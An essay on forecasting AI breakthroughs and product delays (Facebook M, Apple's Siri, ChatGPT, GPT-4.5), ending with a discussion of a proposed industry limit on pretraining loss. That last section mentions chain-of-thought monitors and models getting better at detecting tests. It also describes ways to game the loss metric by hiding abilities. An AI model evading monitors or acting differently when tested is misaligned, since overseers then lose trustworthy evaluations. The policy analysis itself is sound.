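Nobody knows the yearly chance of a breakthrough, so a long wait is evidence about it. Suppose a team thinks the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 20% a year. Its estimate for the first year is 12.5%. After five years without a breakthrough, the probability that the yearly chance is 20% falls from 50% to about 30%, and the team's estimate for the next year falls to 9.5%. The team should then expect a longer wait from that point than it expected at the start.

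If larger experiments make a good method easier to notice, as Forethought argued, growing compute should instead raise the yearly chance. More researchers, or AI systems that do research, could also raise it. In the last row of the table, a rise of two percentage points a year halves the longest waits.

The calculation is most misleading when the method already exists but nobody has recognised it. In 2016, a product team might have given unsupervised learning a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year. But the training objective for text already existed, and once the Transformer appeared in 2017, the wait depended mostly on scaling, though few people could have told the team that.

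### Facebook's M

Facebook began testing M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in August 2015. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, announced it on 26 August (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Meet M, Facebook’s personal assistant that lives inside Messenger*). M could book restaurants and buy gifts as well as answer questions. Rivals such as Siri relied entirely on software, but M had a team of "M trainers" with backgrounds in customer service, according to The Star's *Facebook testing personal digital assistant inside Messenger* (2015).

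Facebook hoped the software would gradually take over. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains that when the software's reply made no sense, a contractor wrote and sent a better one. Each correction also gave the software an example of a good answer. Facebook thought that with enough of this supervised learning, M might one day be ready for all Messenger users.

Facebook's researchers doubted that existing methods were good enough for natural dialogue. In *The long game towards understanding dialog*, a Facebook AI Research post, Lebrun, Bottou and Baroni (2017) wrote that natural dialogue with a chatbot would "require a number of research breakthroughs". They listed M among the company's shorter-term applied projects. The same year, their colleague Jason Weston told Scientific American that the technology was not ready because "certain fundamental research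 is missing".

Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. According to Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M, its personal assistant*, only about 2,000 people in California ever had access to it. The company called M an experiment it had learned a lot from, and did not blame the technology. Still, M fits the fourth premise better than any other case here. Its developers had a working service, a large company's resources and more than two years of corrections from people, but no method that could replace those people. OpenAI released the first GPT five months after M closed, and ChatGPT almost five years after.

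### Apple's rebuilt Siri

When Apple showed a much more capable version of its assistant Siri in June 2024, it did not have to wait for anyone to discover a method, because ChatGPT had been available for 18 months. The new Siri was supposed to draw on a user's messages and other personal data, understand what was on the screen and carry out actions in apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, later said that Apple had expected to deliver it by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring 2025. He told Tom's Guide in *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that a first version was already working when Apple showed the new Siri, and that the company had "high confidence" in it.

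On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that its new AI features for Siri would take longer than it had thought and would arrive "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025). A week later, the Siri director Robby Walker told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Edge Malaysia. Bloomberg had also reported that Apple had only a barely working prototype when it demonstrated the features in a video. Apple then advertised them as a reason to buy the iPhone 16.

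An 80% success rate is impressive in a demonstration, but someone who makes five requests a day would have a day without failures only about one day in three. At 99%, it would be 19 days in 20. The Bell Labs cheque reader could pass difficult cheques to people, but an assistant on hundreds of millions of phones has nobody to take over when it fails.

Federighi said that Apple spent months improving the first version before concluding that its architecture could not reach the necessary quality. Engineers then moved to a second architecture they had been developing in parallel. Mike Rockwell, who took over the Siri team in 2025, gives a slightly different account in TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026). He says the team had a working version in 2025 but found it too incremental, so it rebuilt Siri from scratch. If Walker's figures are right, Rockwell overstated how well that version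 worked.

In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Google's AI in its products, and on 8 June it presented the result as Siri AI, according to Fortune (2026). It released the assistant on 14 September, 27 months after the first announcement and 21 months after Federighi's earliest target. International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* describes the release as an English-only beta that users had to switch on, with a waiting list for some of them and daily limits on features that use Apple's servers. The full version required a recent iPhone.

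Apple added more languages on 26 October. By 6 November it was using the waiting list only when demand was high, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026). Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) reports that other companies can now build actions for the assistant but can't submit them to the App Store until spring.

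Customers in the European Union faced another delay, unrelated to the quality of the software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. Apple wrote that regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely, so it would leave Siri AI out of the first iPhone and iPad release there but still planned to offer it on Macs.

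### A product nobody had scheduled, and a model that disappointed

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022, without announcing a date in advance. It had finished training the underlying model early that year, and some developers had been paying to use GPT-3 since 2020. OpenAI trained the newer model further on conversations and people's ratings of its answers, and put it on a simple web page. The method and the compute were available before anyone had ChatGPT in their product plans. Bengio's five-year forecast was about right for this kind of system, but a competitor could not have used it to work out which product to prepare for.

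More compute does not guarantee a better product either. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was larger than GPT-4, but in Kaplan's comparison it scored below o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024. Less than two months after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers and offered them a cheaper one. A team that had planned its product around the next large model would have got that model, but might have been better off with one trained differently.

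| Product | Announced | Planned release | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook M | 26 August 2015 | No date for a wide release | Closed on 19 January 2018 | Probably no method for open-ended dialogue |
| Apple's new Siri | June 2024 | December 2024 or spring 2025 | Beta on 14 September 2026 | Unreliable first version, then a rebuild |
| Siri AI on iPhones in the EU | 8 June 2026 | No date | Left out of the September release | Dispute over EU rules |
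| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | None | Available the same day | No delay |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | On time, but soon withdrawn for developers | Reasoning models gained more than a larger model did |

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often each stage causes a delay. But they show that a product can be almost two years late even when the necessary kind of algorithm already exists.

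### Development time once a general model exists

A general model can make simpler products much faster to develop. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and runs AI Fund, which creates AI start-ups, gave an example in *The Near Future of AI*, a talk at Stanford (Ng, 2023). To build a program that decides whether a restaurant review is positive or negative using supervised learning, he said, a team might need a month to collect labelled examples, a few months to train a model and a few more to put it into service, or realistically six to 12 months in all. With a language model, a developer can write the instructions in minutes or hours and have a system running in hours or days. Ng wrote a small working version on stage.

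The time saved comes mainly from the stages that used to depend on each product's own data. Someone else has already paid for a model that can read reviews, route emails and answer questions, so the developer only has to describe the task.

This also changes how a company should choose what to build. When a feature took six months, Ng's teams first had a product manager study it and talk to users, then hoped it would work. Now, he said, many companies build all ten of their ideas, release them and keep the ones people use. If each idea has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. One team would need five years to build all ten at six months each, but only about a month at two days each, so it no longer has to predict which idea will work.

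Ng's figures describe a first version of a simple tool, and he has a commercial interest in more people building such tools. His own start-ups take much longer. AI Fund spends three months building a technical prototype and talking to customers, and about a third of projects fail at that stage. He expected companies to need another decade to work out good uses for generative AI. He also warned against releasing untested features that could cause harm, which rules out this approach for much of medicine and banking.

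Apple's experience fits these limits. A developer can tolerate a review classifier that is wrong one time in ten, but an assistant that sends one in ten messages to the wrong person is unusable. Building the prototype quickly does little to shorten the work of fixing those errors.

### Planning without a date

A company that doesn't know when an advance will come can make its product depend less on the date. One way is to have people do what the software can't, as Facebook did with M. This allows an early release, but the cost grows with the number of users. Messenger had more than 700 million users in 2015. If each had made one request a week that took a contractor five minutes, Facebook would have needed about a million people working eight-hour shifts every day. The cheque reader was more practical because it reduced the work from the first day, and banks did not need it to improve.

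The cheque reader also had a narrow task. A company can build a product for the part of a problem that existing methods handle well. In 2017 Scientific American described chatbots that did well as long as the conversation followed a script. A company could have used one in a service that only changes delivery dates, without waiting for research on open-ended dialogue. It could have set a launch date, though the service would have lacked most of what people wanted from M.

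Some teams design products for a model that does not exist yet. This is safest when the product already works but costs too much to run. If answering a request costs a dollar and customers will pay 20 cents, the cost has to fall fivefold. That would take about 17 months at the 3.2-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms, or about a year at the 5.3-fold fall they found in actual prices for difficult science questions. The plan is much riskier if the product needs an ability that current models lack, because scores on individual tasks are hard to forecast, as Owen found.

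A better model can also make a product unnecessary. Ng gave the example of Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into pictures of them as astronauts or scientists. Its revenue rose steeply until December 2022 and then collapsed. He compared it to an early iPhone app that turned the phone into a flashlight. Both were good ideas, but they added only a little software to another company's technology. He thought more durable businesses would combine AI with knowledge that a model's developer lacks. For example, one of AI Fund's companies uses weather and ocean data to advise ships' captains on speed and route, which cuts fuel use by about 10%.

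A larger company can pay for several methods at once. In the earlier table, three independent methods cut the median wait from 6.6 years to 2.2. The gain is smaller if they all depend on the same missing idea. Apple hedged in this way with its second architecture, which gave it an alternative when the first one failed but was not ready in time to prevent a long delay. Apple has since hedged again by building its latest models with Google while still developing its own. Mark Quinn, a former Apple employee, told Observer that Apple had decided to license technology that was becoming a commodity and to concentrate on the consumer product, where it was strongest.

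Companies can also stop announcing dates. After the March 2025 delay, Federighi refused to give a new date until the software was ready for people to try.

### Abilities that arrive before safeguards

An ability may also arrive before anyone is ready for it. On 22 November 2026, in the post that gave OpenAI's loss figures, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits for their models, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit and milestone. The plan uses conditions instead of dates, so no one has to predict when either the ability or the safeguard will arrive.

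Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which scan the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at detecting when someone is testing them. Pachocki thinks AI will speed up safety research too, but probably not enough for pretraining to advance as fast as it could.

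A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it also accounts for better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers who never exceed 10²⁶ FLOP will still increase their effective compute ninefold in two years. Zvi reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred a limit on loss for this reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Ajeya Cotra also welcomed the proposal or the data behind it, and Microsoft promised to publish its own pretraining progress.

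International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The proposal also needs OpenAI's competitors to agree. Dario Amodei has called for developers to "pace the frontier", but Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic and developers of open-weight models would accept a cap on loss. Zvi points out that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and that securities rules may make it hard for the company to publish comparable figures before 14 December.

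Developers who share a limit also need to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 600 on the same passage, but one divides it into 800 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. If training had to stop once loss fell below 0.70, only the second developer would have to stop. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove the difference.

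Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite, which an auditor would notice at once. A subtler version might make the model give 2% of tokens a thousandth of the probability it should. This would raise the loss by about 0.14, from 0.69 to 0.83 for example, and leave the model's other predictions almost unchanged.

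Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to bring out any hidden abilities. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company could have good reasons to change its training objective or tokens. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

The proposal as written would not limit post-training, which produced most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build more capable models without crossing the limit.

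While the limit was in force, developers could also keep finding better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. If methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could resume after two years with methods nine times as efficient, and abilities might then jump. If gw's account of OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 is right, a backlog of unused improvements has already sped up progress in the industry. A rival might also steal the new methods and ignore the limit. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI down creates some backlog, and that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. They support the proposal but would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

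Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on computing power or mandatory delays before release. He also argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, the monitoring milestone is hard to predict, like the breakthrough in the waiting-time calculation, while loss follows a trend. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, its models would reach the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities about six months after reaching a loss of 0.76. If the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, it has only a 5% chance of arriving within those six months. Even with a 50% yearly chance, the figure is 29%. Developers who kept to the agreement would therefore probably reach the limit before the milestone arrived, and could not say how long they would have to stay there.
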